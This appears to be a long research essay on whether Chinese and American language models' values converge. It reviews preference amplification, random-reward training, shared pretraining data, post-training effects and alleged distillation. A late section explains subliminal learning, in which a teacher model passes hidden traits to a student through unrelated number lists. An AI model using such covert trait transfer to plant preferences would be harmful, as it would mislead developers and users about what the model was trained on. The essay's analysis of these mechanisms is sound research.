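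π₁(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*)^γ × exp(*r*_true(*y*)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When two answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for both, so only the exponent γ changes their relative probability. If α is positive, γ is greater than 1, and the answer that was already more common becomes even more common.

The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The more typical answer tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness, with α at 0.57 when typicality was measured with Llama 3.1, an American base model, and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, a Chinese one. Both models therefore predicted, to some extent, what these raters would like. But typical text may also be clearer, even when two answers are equally correct, so part of α could be a reasonable preference for good writing.

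GRPO itself somewhat concentrates a model's answers because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. Without the division, the push toward a rewarded answer that the model already gives 95% of the time is about 19% as strong as the push at 50%. With the division, it is about 44% as strong, so the last few minority answers disappear sooner. But in the simulation in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the division raised the share of training effort that went to nearly settled prompts only from 14.3% to 17.0%. The division also speeds up learning when the rewarded answer is rare, so which answer becomes dominant still depends on the judge.

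### More agreement without a new common value

Suppose graders consider "yes" and "no" equally good answers to a moral question but prefer typical text, with α = 0.6. If β = 0.2, then γ is 4. An American model starts with a 0.70 probability of answering "no". Chinese model A leans slightly toward "no", and Chinese model B leans slightly toward "yes". The table shows the effect of giving all three models the same training.

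| Probability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| American model answers "no" | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Chinese model A answers "no" | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| American model and A give the same answer | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Chinese model B answers "no" | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| American model and B give the same answer | 0.46 | 0.19 |

Agreement with A rises from 54% to 81%, although no grader favoured "no" and neither model's more likely answer has changed. Agreement with B falls because the training also exaggerates differences. The effect over a whole questionnaire depends on how often the two models leaned the same way before the training. If they did so on 80% of questions, with leans as mild as these, overall agreement would rise from 52% to 69%, but if they did so on only half, it would stay at 50%.

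Amplification therefore requires an initial similarity, which must come from another source, such as shared web text. Researchers can remove much of the exaggeration by comparing only each model's most frequent answer. In the example, these answers would match on 80% of questions both before and after training.

An exponent of 4 makes the effect easy to see, but the real exponent may be much smaller for opinions. Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary preference data mostly shifted the probability of a stance by about 0.1 or less. Strong amplification should have caused larger shifts wherever the model already clearly favored one stance.

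Models can become predictable without becoming alike, as their fiction shows. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) finds that models keep reusing one name for their characters, but the name Google's Gemma uses most often is "Elara", while for some others it is "Elias". Researchers traced one model's habit of writing about Elias and a lighthouse to training content, specifically 3,053 stories in the data used after pretraining.

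### How much variety training removes

The evidence on how training affects the variety of a model's answers is mixed. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study in which SFT preserved this variety and DPO reduced it. After this training, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, got answers that all meant the same thing. However, many of those questions have one correct answer, which a good model should give every time. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some model families lose most of their variety during SFT and others during DPO, and that some models' answers are more varied than the human or other data they should match.

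A better test uses questions whose options are equally good. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose evenly among several options, and they gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the odds in favour of the model's usual choice were more than a million to one. A model that gives the same reply to a moral question 20 times in a survey may therefore do so for reasons that have little to do with conviction.

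*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the study that looks most directly at values. The team gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, each set in 625 invented situations that differed in, for example, economic conditions and social norms. They converted the answers into scores on ten broad values, such as tradition, achievement and benevolence, giving each model a cloud of scores instead of a single profile. They then compared Bloom 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with their instruction-tuned versions. In all three pairs, the instruction-tuned version had a tighter cloud with a different centre, but the direction of the shift varied between models.

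This result fits amplification, but it rests on only three pairs, and the team did not separate SFT from preference optimisation or hold the data constant. They show the tightening in a two-dimensional UMAP projection, which can distort how spread out a group of points is. The comparison with people is even harder to interpret. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less than the population of any country in the survey. But one model answering in many situations is more like one person answering repeatedly than like a nation, and we would expect one person to vary less than a nation.

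Zhang, Chen and colleagues also suggest that larger models have tighter values because they must compress more text into general rules. Their figures don't clearly support this. The open models, most of which were small, had a lower average spread (0.110) than the closed commercial models (0.159). Among the closed models, the spread ranged from 0.065 for GPT-4.1-mini to 0.480 for Claude Opus 4.6.

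The different directions of movement don't by themselves contradict the method hypothesis, since models that start with different values have to move in different directions to converge. But the finished models don't all have similar values. The team sorted the survey's human respondents into five types and matched each model to the closest one. DeepSeek's chat model, Kimi K2 (from the Chinese company Moonshot) and all six OpenAI models were closest to a rare type that scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Doubao (from the Chinese company ByteDance), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were closest to a more conventional type. Both groups include Chinese and American models, which is some evidence of cross-bloc similarity, but also evidence that present methods don't lead every model to the same values.

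Amplification combined with shared text is a confound for the reasoning hypothesis, because the text can give two models the same mild lean and training can then enlarge it. For the method hypothesis, amplification is a scope condition, because the hypothesis assumes present training, including amplification. It is not the mechanism that the hypothesis needs, because it would enlarge the opposite lean just as readily. Amplification is more useful to the human-record hypothesis, which has to explain why a model that represents many people's values would adopt the most common ones by default. Graders who reward typical answers would be one reason.

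### Random rewards

If an algorithm has tendencies of its own, they should show up when the rewards contain no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and gave each answer a reward of 0 or 1 at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers and 24.1 points when they rewarded only incorrect ones. Neither random rewards nor rewards for incorrect answers improved the Llama and OLMo 2 models much, and some of them got worse.

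Qwen often worked through problems by writing computer code, even though it couldn't run the code. The other models mostly lacked this habit. Qwen's answers were right 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% when they didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code from 65% to more than 90%, so it made a useful habit more common without teaching Qwen any mathematics.

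A later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much a token's probability can change in one update, often to 20% of its old value. A token with probability 0.9 can rise by only 11% before it reaches 1, so it never meets the upper limit, whereas a token with probability 0.1 meets it at 0.12. Random rewards push every token up and down about equally often, but the limit cuts short more upward pushes on rare tokens than on common ones, so the model's common habits become more frequent.

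This explanation is still disputed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes two alternatives and concludes that the question is open. The first is that Qwen's pretraining data included the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Random rewards may then have made Qwen more likely to recall memorized answers, as *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes. On AIME 2025, a test written after Qwen's training data was collected, Shao and colleagues found that rewards not based on the correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The second alternative is that stronger models benefit more from random rewards, and that the bias from clipping is too small to matter.

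Whichever explanation is right, the result depends heavily on the model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo 2 on identical answers and random rewards, and the outcomes still differed. Random rewards also don't always strengthen a model's existing habits. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found, in a simplified setting, that random rewards on a broad range of prompts made a model's outputs more random and badly damaged its abilities.

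These experiments measured mathematics and similar skills, so applying them to values is a guess. A judge's scores on moral questions may be partly noise. If clipping works as Shao and colleagues think, training on those scores could strengthen whatever moral answers pretraining had made common. When two companies pretrain on similar text, that would be another confound for the reasoning hypothesis. For the method hypothesis, clipping is a scope condition, like the other forms of amplification, because the algorithm strengthens a habit that came from pretraining.

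A direct test would be to train Chinese and American base models with random rewards on moral questions where they initially lean in opposite directions. If both moved toward the same answers, the algorithm itself would be biased toward those answers, which would give the method hypothesis a mechanism. The shared algorithm would instead be increasing the difference between the models if each moved further in its original direction.

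## Shared pretraining text

The mild leans that later training amplifies probably come from the text models learn from before anyone trains them as assistants. Chinese and American companies gather much of this text from the same web. But companies can share text in several senses, with different consequences for value convergence.

### What the companies collect

Many collections of training text start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that regularly copies a large part of the public web. Its March 2025 crawl holds about 2.7 billion pages. According to Meta's 2023 report on the first Llama models, 67% of their training text came from this archive and another 15% from C4, a filtered extract of it. DeepSeek's 2024 report on its first language models describes removing duplicates from 91 Common Crawl snapshots, so both American and Chinese developers have relied on the archive.

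Later reports disclose less. The Llama 3 report gives a total of about 15 trillion tokens and a rough split by subject, but doesn't name the sources. Alibaba reports 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects for Qwen3. Moonshot reports 15.5 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and "knowledge" for Kimi K2. Neither company says how much of the text is Chinese or which archives it came from.

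Outsiders can properly compare training sets only for fully open models, and some of those sets overlap a lot. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) reports that Olmo 3 shares seven datasets with SmolLM3 and seven with Marin. SmolLM3 and Marin are also open models, and neither is Chinese.

Companies that download different monthly crawls from Common Crawl probably still have many of the same articles. Common Crawl compares its crawls using a digital fingerprint of each page's content, and finds an overlap about as small as the method's 1% error. However, a small change to a page gives it a new fingerprint, so an old article with a new sidebar counts as new content. DeepSeek's figures suggest that much of the text recurs. Removing duplicates within one crawl eliminated 22% of documents, while removing them across all 91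 crawls eliminated 90%.

The archive also contains much less Chinese than the web does. Common Crawl's recent crawls have been a little under half English and about 5% Chinese. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism*, from a group that studies languages on the internet, puts Chinese at 19% of all web pages and English at 20%, though some of its figures are estimates. On the million most visited sites, the Chinese share is only 2.8% and the English share is 21.8%. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites. A Chinese developer who relied on the archive would train mostly on text in other languages. One who wanted more Chinese text would have to find it elsewhere, and an American company is less likely to have that data.

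### Same documents, same culture, same human life

Two models might learn from the same article that smacking a child is wrong. They might learn it from different articles whose writers share a culture, such as parenting columns in two American newspapers. Or they might learn it from writers who have little in common except experience with parents and children. These three kinds of sharing have different implications for the four hypotheses.

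| Hypothesis | Same documents | Different documents, same culture | Different documents, same human life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Confound | Confound | Confound |
| Method | Confound | Confound | Confound, or a scope condition if the hypothesis covers only human writing |
| Human-record | Confound | Confound | Mechanism |
| Forecast | Counts if it lasts | Counts if it lasts | Counts if it lasts |

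Deleting duplicates doesn't remove a shared culture, which makes that culture easy to overlook. Suppose an American and a Chinese company removed every page their training data had in common. If both were left with mostly English text by writers with similar opinions, their models could still agree for a reason that wouldn't apply to a model trained on medieval Arabic. Supporting the human-record hypothesis therefore requires evidence from samples that differ in culture.

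Even the experiences that humans share are a confound for the reasoning hypothesis. Nearly all writers dislike pain, and a model could pick up their aversion to cruelty from the text without reasoning about it. People may have reached some of their moral views by reasoning, so the text may contain reasoned conclusions. In that case, the evidence for convergence is the agreement among people, and two models that repeat it add very little.

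### How alike identical text makes two models

Shared documents could account for any amount of agreement between models if identical text guaranteed identical models. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) tested how closely models trained on the same text agree in their next-token predictions. They used Pythia, a family of open models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. At each size, they compared five copies with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training. They measured how much two copies' next-token predictions differed using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence.

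The copies went through four phases:

1. Until about step 16, every copy gives all tokens nearly equal probability, and little changes.
2. From step 16 to step 256, the copies learn how common each token is regardless of context. They quickly become more alike, since the frequencies are the same for all of them.
3. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they start using context. Each does so in its own way, and they sharply diverge.
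4. After that, the larger models slowly become more alike again. The smallest ones don't, and finish about as far apart as they started.

The divergence in the third phase is surprising because every copy's predictions keep improving. Models can evidently fit the text better even as their predictions grow less alike. If they all fitted the text perfectly, their predictions would be identical, and the larger models' reconvergence is consistent with slow progress toward that point.

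In the study by Fehlauer and colleagues, model copies trained on identical text agreed most on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they ended up less alike than before training. Words like "betrayal" and "duty" are nouns and fairly uncommon, so models trained on identical text may disagree more about morality than about grammar. This is a guess, since the study measured token predictions, not values, and the leading models are much larger than the ones it tested.

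If the pattern does extend to large models and to values, it is enough to explain the finding by Mazeika and colleagues that more capable models have more similar utilities. Larger models fit the same text more closely, so they differ less by accident.

### Different datasets

Ceron and colleagues come closest to testing models trained on separate text. They chose Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia because no dataset appears in more than one model's pretraining. They drew a random sample of about 175,000 to 475,000 English documents from each training set and had language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Every pretraining set had 1.7 to 2.6 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones.

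They then looked at eight policy issues, including migration, social welfare and environmental protection. A dataset's stance on an issue was (*S* − *O*)/(*S* + *O*), where *S* is the number of documents that support the policy and *O* the number that oppose it. The datasets' stances were nearly the same, with an average correlation of 0.96 (counting the two collections used for Olmo 3 separately). The main exceptions were foreign and economic policy, where the datasets leaned the same way but to different degrees.

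The team measured the models' own stances with 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They presented each statement in 72 versions and asked about each version 30 times. The correlation between a model's stances and those of its training data averaged 0.88. For Olmo 3, it was already at least 0.91 in the base model and was 0.93 in the finished assistant, which suggests that pretraining had set the general direction of its stances. The correlation for Pythia, 0.66, was not statistically significant because the model gave many invalid answers.

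A correlation over eight issues is imprecise (the 95% interval for Falcon 2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98), and Ceron and colleagues say it doesn't establish cause. The claim that the training sets don't overlap is also questionable. Falcon's dataset consists of filtered Common Crawl pages, and much of Olmo 3's web text and part of Pythia's also come from Common Crawl. Although the teams used no dataset by the same name, they may well have kept many of the same pages. And since nearly all the text is English, the comparison doesn't remove the influence of a shared culture. It does show that three teams could filter the web in different ways and barely change the political leaning of the text.

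### Different languages and different centuries

Models that are each trained on a different language share far fewer documents. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022) compared separate models for English, Chinese, German, Czech and Arabic. These older models turn a sentence into a list of numbers and don't write text. The researchers put verbs into questions like "Should I [verb]?", found the direction along which the resulting lists varied most, and used each verb's position along it as a moral score from about −1 (bad) to 1 (good).

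The scores correlated closely across languages, from 0.86 to 0.92, with the Chinese and English models at 0.91. In a single model trained on all five languages, the Chinese and English scores were slightly more similar, at 0.94, and the team suspects some interference from English.

This is the best available evidence that different documents about the same human life can produce the same values, but it has two weaknesses. The high correlations come from models that the team had already tuned on translations of one English dataset, which removed some of their independence. Without that tuning, the scores of the English, German and Czech models barely matched human judgements. The dataset concerns whether one sentence follows from another, so the tuning may only have made existing moral associations easier to read.

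The other weakness is that the method relies on short, unambiguous phrases about which almost every society would agree, such as whether smiling is better than killing. Chinese and American people differ over loyalty, casual sex and corporal punishment. Agreement about simple verbs is little evidence of whether models trained separately on Chinese and American writing would differ in the same way.

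Text from other centuries gives a stronger contrast. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on 3.1 billion words of Polish published before 1918. The smaller model continued the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia" with the antisemitic stereotype of the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger model continued a neutral news opening with a birth notice unrelated to ethnicity. Two samples are very weak evidence, and continuing a prejudiced text is different from endorsing it. But a base model learns only from its training text, so a developer who turned this one into an assistant would start with different material from a developer working with the modern web.

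Talkie is a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text published before 1930. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people had to predict how either Talkie or GPT-5.5 would judge situations such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support the household. Before and after the task, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who had talked to Talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group.

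Talkie's moral judgements apparently struck people as worse than they had expected of the past, but the experiment measured their reactions, not how far Talkie's values differ from GPT-5.5's. The researchers also picked 12 questions from about 420, and Talkie differs from GPT-5.5 in size and training as well as in the age of its text. A better comparison for Talkie might be a model like *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which was trained from scratch on classical Chinese. Its developers built it to study what a model knows about events after its text ends, but it shares hardly any documents with Talkie, and the two models' texts come from cultures that had much less contact than today's. Asking both models the same moral questions, in wording each could understand, would be informative even if their answers were clumsy.

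### Before and after post-training

If pretraining text explains why finished models agree, their base models should agree already. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven base models with the chat models that the same companies made from them through post-training (everything after pretraining). The models have 7 to 9 billion weights. Three pairs are Western (Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 4 and the French company Mistral's 7B model) and four are Chinese (Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, 01.AI's Yi 1.5 and Zhipu's GLM 4).

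The models read short accounts of disputes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and is shot down, and the two governments disagree about whether the incursion was a navigation error. The models had to say which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent tried every pairing of eight countries, in both orders and with the roles reversed. They kept 31 of the 79 scenarios, those in which the models usually chose different countries for the two questions, as they would if their answers reflected real preferences.

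Their measure is the logarithm of the odds that the model sides with China, averaged over its disputes with the other seven countries. Zero means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. Asked in English, the four Chinese pairs scored as follows:

| Model | Base | After post-training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
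| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

All three Western models moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. In total, six of the seven models moved in the direction one would guess from the developer's home country. With so few models, that could be chance (p = 0.125), although a test that accounts for the size of the changes gives p = 0.032.

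The Chinese companies' models differ a great deal from one another, which a phrase like "the values of Chinese models" obscures. Only Qwen clearly favours China overall, most strongly over Japan and the United States (+4.39 and +4.34) and much less over Indonesia (+0.78). Yi favours China over the United States and, barely, over Japan, but favours the other country in every other pairing. Baichuan favours China only over Venezuela and Indonesia.

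Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training. The evidence is fairly strong for Qwen, because its base model readily answered "A" or "B" and showed almost no preference. They acknowledge that other base models may have preferences that this kind of question doesn't reveal. The base models also aren't quite neutral. Apart from GLM, whose "base" version may already contain some assistant training, all six lean slightly against China, and Yi's −0.47 means odds of about 1.6 to 1. If Chinese and Western base models learned from similar text, we would expect them to share a mild lean like this.

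The paper describes Qwen's base model as pretrained mainly on Chinese text, but gives no figure. The proportion matters because neutrality in a model trained mostly on Chinese sources would be good evidence that such sources don't make models favour China, while neutrality in one trained mostly on English would be no evidence about the effect of Chinese text. The size of the bias also depends on how the question is asked. When Qwen had to explain its reasoning in a sentence or two before answering, it chose China about as often as the other country, and its log-odds fell to +0.84.

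The title is partly misleading, because post-training also uses data, and the paper's results don't show which part of post-training changed Qwen. Training for something else, such as harmlessness, could also have shifted Qwen's view of countries without "the humans" intending it.

Studies of morality also find that models resemble each other before post-training and diverge after it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* compared seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. In every base model, internal directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity each separated Reddit posts about that concern from other posts better than chance. Post-training sharpened the separation for care in the smaller Llama model and for sanctity in Mistral, but weakened it for all five concerns in the smallest Qwen model.

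Post-training also made the questionnaire answers of the Llama and Mistral models more sensitive to a push along these directions, but it made those of the Qwen models two to four times less sensitive. These findings are about how models represent the five concerns, not how much importance the models give those concerns.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compared finished versions of the same base model by which moral and factual questions they gave way on when a user pushed back. Versions with different post-training gave way on different questions. A finished version's own DPO checkpoint best predicted its pattern. Another version made from the same base was a much worse predictor, and the base model was the worst.

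### Agreement from one stage, differences from another

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping pretraining data makes models' values converge, while Bladon and Bent trace a difference in values to post-training. These claims are compatible, because shared text could give Chinese and American models the same view of poverty, cruelty and divorce, and separate post-training could then make them disagree on the few topics where the companies' aims or example answers differ. This also fits the political data from Ceron and colleagues, who found that Olmo 3's post-training data leaned the same way as its pretraining data, so post-training did not push the model in a new direction on those issues.

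A third explanation also fits the answers of finished models. Base models may agree only weakly, and similar post-training, such as training every assistant to be harmless, may produce most of the agreement as well as the differences. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking the base and finished versions of Chinese and American models the same questions about private morality and rival countries. If shared text is responsible for the agreement, the base models should already agree on private morality, and post-training should add little. If agreement on private morality is low among the base models and high among the finished ones, post-training is responsible.

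Base models answer inconsistently, which would make them look less alike than they are. One remedy is to train them all to answer multiple-choice questions on topics unrelated to values, then correct the results for any remaining inconsistency.

Researchers could also take a Chinese and an American base model and post-train one copy of each on a Chinese company's data and another on an American company's data, which would produce four models. If the values follow the post-training data, the two models trained on the same data will match, whichever base they started from. Liu and colleagues did part of this when they trained Llama, Qwen and OLMo on the same mixtures of opinion. Using the companies' own post-training data is harder because they rarely release it.

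Neither experiment separates the three kinds of sharing, which would require controlling the pretraining text itself. *Double Trouble* (2026) offers a possible design, though it wasn't about values. Its small models all had the same architecture and training recipe, but some were trained only on English and others on English plus one of eight other languages, including Chinese. The study included checks for the amount of English, the total amount of training and whether the models had seen the same documents.

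For values, the useful comparison would use three pairs of models. Researchers would train the first pair on the same documents with different seeds, the second on separate documents from the same language and culture, and the third on separate documents from two cultures with little contact. Suppose agreement on moral questions was 0.90, 0.88 and 0.55 respectively. Sharing the exact documents would then hardly matter, while a shared culture would account for a large part of the agreement. The remaining 0.55 would have to come from what human lives have in common or from the training method, which all the models would share.

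## Model outputs and weights passed between developers

One company can train its model on answers that another company's model wrote, which is a more direct way to share training content than collecting the same web pages. Toner (2026), in testimony to a US Senate committee, defines this practice, called distillation, as prompting one model for outputs that can serve as training data for another. The model that writes the answers is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. If a student agrees with its teacher about divorce, for example, it may simply have learned the teacher's answer.

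### How answers and weights travel

In the best-documented cases, American developers trained on the outputs of Chinese models. The Olmo 3 team openly used answers from DeepSeek R1 and Qwen models, and the American think tank CNAS (2026) lists Olmo 3 among the legitimate uses of distillation. Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Raschka's *Inkling architecture benchmark notes*, this data was used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and most of the later computing power went into reinforcement learning. American companies also use one another's outputs. When a lawyer asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to train Grok, Elon Musk answered "Partly",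 according to DSHR's Blog (2026).

A developer can also get a model's answers from a public dataset. OpenAI models generated Alpaca's roughly 52,000 answers and the chatbot's side of the WildChat conversations, and developers in either country can download both datasets. But training on the two datasets moved models towards different stances on immigration, so two companies that train on "GPT data" may have used quite different content.

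Some companies collect model-written text unintentionally. People have posted ChatGPT's answers online since its release in November 2022, and web crawls pick them up. In supplementary material to its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek denied deliberately adding synthetic text to the pretraining data but said that some of the web pages in it contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

Developers can also continue training a model whose weights another company has published, and the new model starts with whatever the original learned in pretraining. In January 2025, DeepSeek released versions of Meta's Llama that it had fine-tuned on answers from its own R1 model, so these models combine an American company's pretraining with a Chinese company's example answers. A month later, the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had trained to answer questions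 on topics the Chinese government censors.

Building on Chinese weights has since become common. The investment firm Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites a report that Qwen's share of new fine-tunes and adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. A survey that grouped such models by the nationality of the company that finished them would partly be comparing models built on Qwen with each other. Further training can change a model's answers, as R1 1776 shows for censored topics. But two models built on the same base are likely to keep much of what they inherited on topics where neither developer has retrained its model, such as smacking children.

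### What the American companies allege

The flow from American models to Chinese ones is potentially much larger, but the evidence for it comes mostly from accusers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to improve their own. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the companies mainly targeted reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. In some of the exchanges it attributed to DeepSeek, Claude also graded answers and rewrote politically sensitive queries, such as those about dissidents or party leaders, into forms that would pass censorship.

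This allegation comes from one party, a competitor that used it to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. Anthropic expressed high confidence in its attributions but did not release the exchanges for outsiders to check. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Anthropic had announced no lawsuits against them, according to *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026). OpenAI had made a similar accusation earlier that month in a memo to a US House committee. *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that the memo accused DeepSeek of efforts to "free-ride" on American models, and that DeepSeek had not commented publicly.

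The alleged volumes grew during the year. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes later collection by seven Chinese companies. It gives no total for one of them, SenseTime.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
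| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | None | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |

Lawfare describes a letter to American lawmakers in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. That total probably includes some of the exchanges counted in an earlier claim.

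Three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, have made the broader accusation that six Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy (Caixin Global, *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds*, 2026). China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique common throughout the industry, including in the United States (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). In that reply, the ministry did not claim that Chinese companies never train on American outputs.

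Claims about particular models are harder to assess. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from American models, but some researchers pointed to a lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot's Kimi K3 had learned from OpenAI's models (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). By 30 September, OpenAI was accusing Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Some Chinese companies have probably trained on the outputs of American models, since the practice is so common, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of this material reached any given model.

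One of the September allegations would affect measurements of convergence even if distillation had no effect on values. Anthropic claims that Moonshot silently forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as Kimi's, and that it did this almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period. If so, a researcher who sent a questionnaire to Kimi over the internet might have received Claude's answers, which would make the two models appear to agree closely. Researchers can avoid this problem by running Kimi's published weights on their own computers.

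### Whether data gathered for coding carries values

Moonshot and MiniMax account for about 99% of the exchanges in the February statement, and Anthropic says they wanted skills rather than opinions. DeepSeek's collection of 150,000 exchanges is smaller but more directly about values. It could still matter, since Bhatia and colleagues moved a model's stance on abortion a long way with 9,453 pairs of answers. But rewriting political questions to suit Chinese censors would make DeepSeek's models less like American ones on those topics, even though Claude would have written the text, because DeepSeek's prompts determined which values it expressed.

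Data with no moral content might still carry values through subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the set-up. Researchers tell a teacher model, for example, that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue a list of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student model trained on these lists, which never mention cats, sometimes starts to name the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues also transmitted traits through code and written mathematical reasoning.

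Their explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. In a simplified version, suppose that acquiring the trait shifted the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any given input, this changes the teacher's output by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how the output responds to small changes in the weights. The student then takes one training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. Its weights shift by *s* = η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is a small positive step size, and so

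*s* · Δ = η |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input is about. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

Companies that pretrain their own models don't share starting weights, which should limit subliminal learning between their models. Most experiments support this. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama student trained on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers and the Llama student in a few percent, up from none in 1,000. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals between OLMo and Qwen and found no transfer in either direction. Skill transfer seems to be similarly limited. In *Beyond Owls*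 (2026), a Qwen model that was good at counting letters wrote answers to unrelated instructions. Training on those answers improved letter counting in another copy of the same Qwen model, but a student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what the teacher and student had in common. They trained students on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal, and counted a success when a student gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did. When both came from the same Pythia model, 97% of runs succeeded, and the median rise in probability among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and were pretrained on text in a different order, 19% of runs succeeded, with a median rise of 0.8 points. Between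 Pythia and OLMo, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. The effect can therefore occur without a shared starting model, but it was usually small in those cases.

The gap between same-model and different-model pairs became less consistent when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished text. In that setting, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. A company can get full probabilities from open weights such as Qwen's or Kimi's, but generally not from written answers collected from Claude. This kind of transfer may therefore be easier from Chinese models to American ones.

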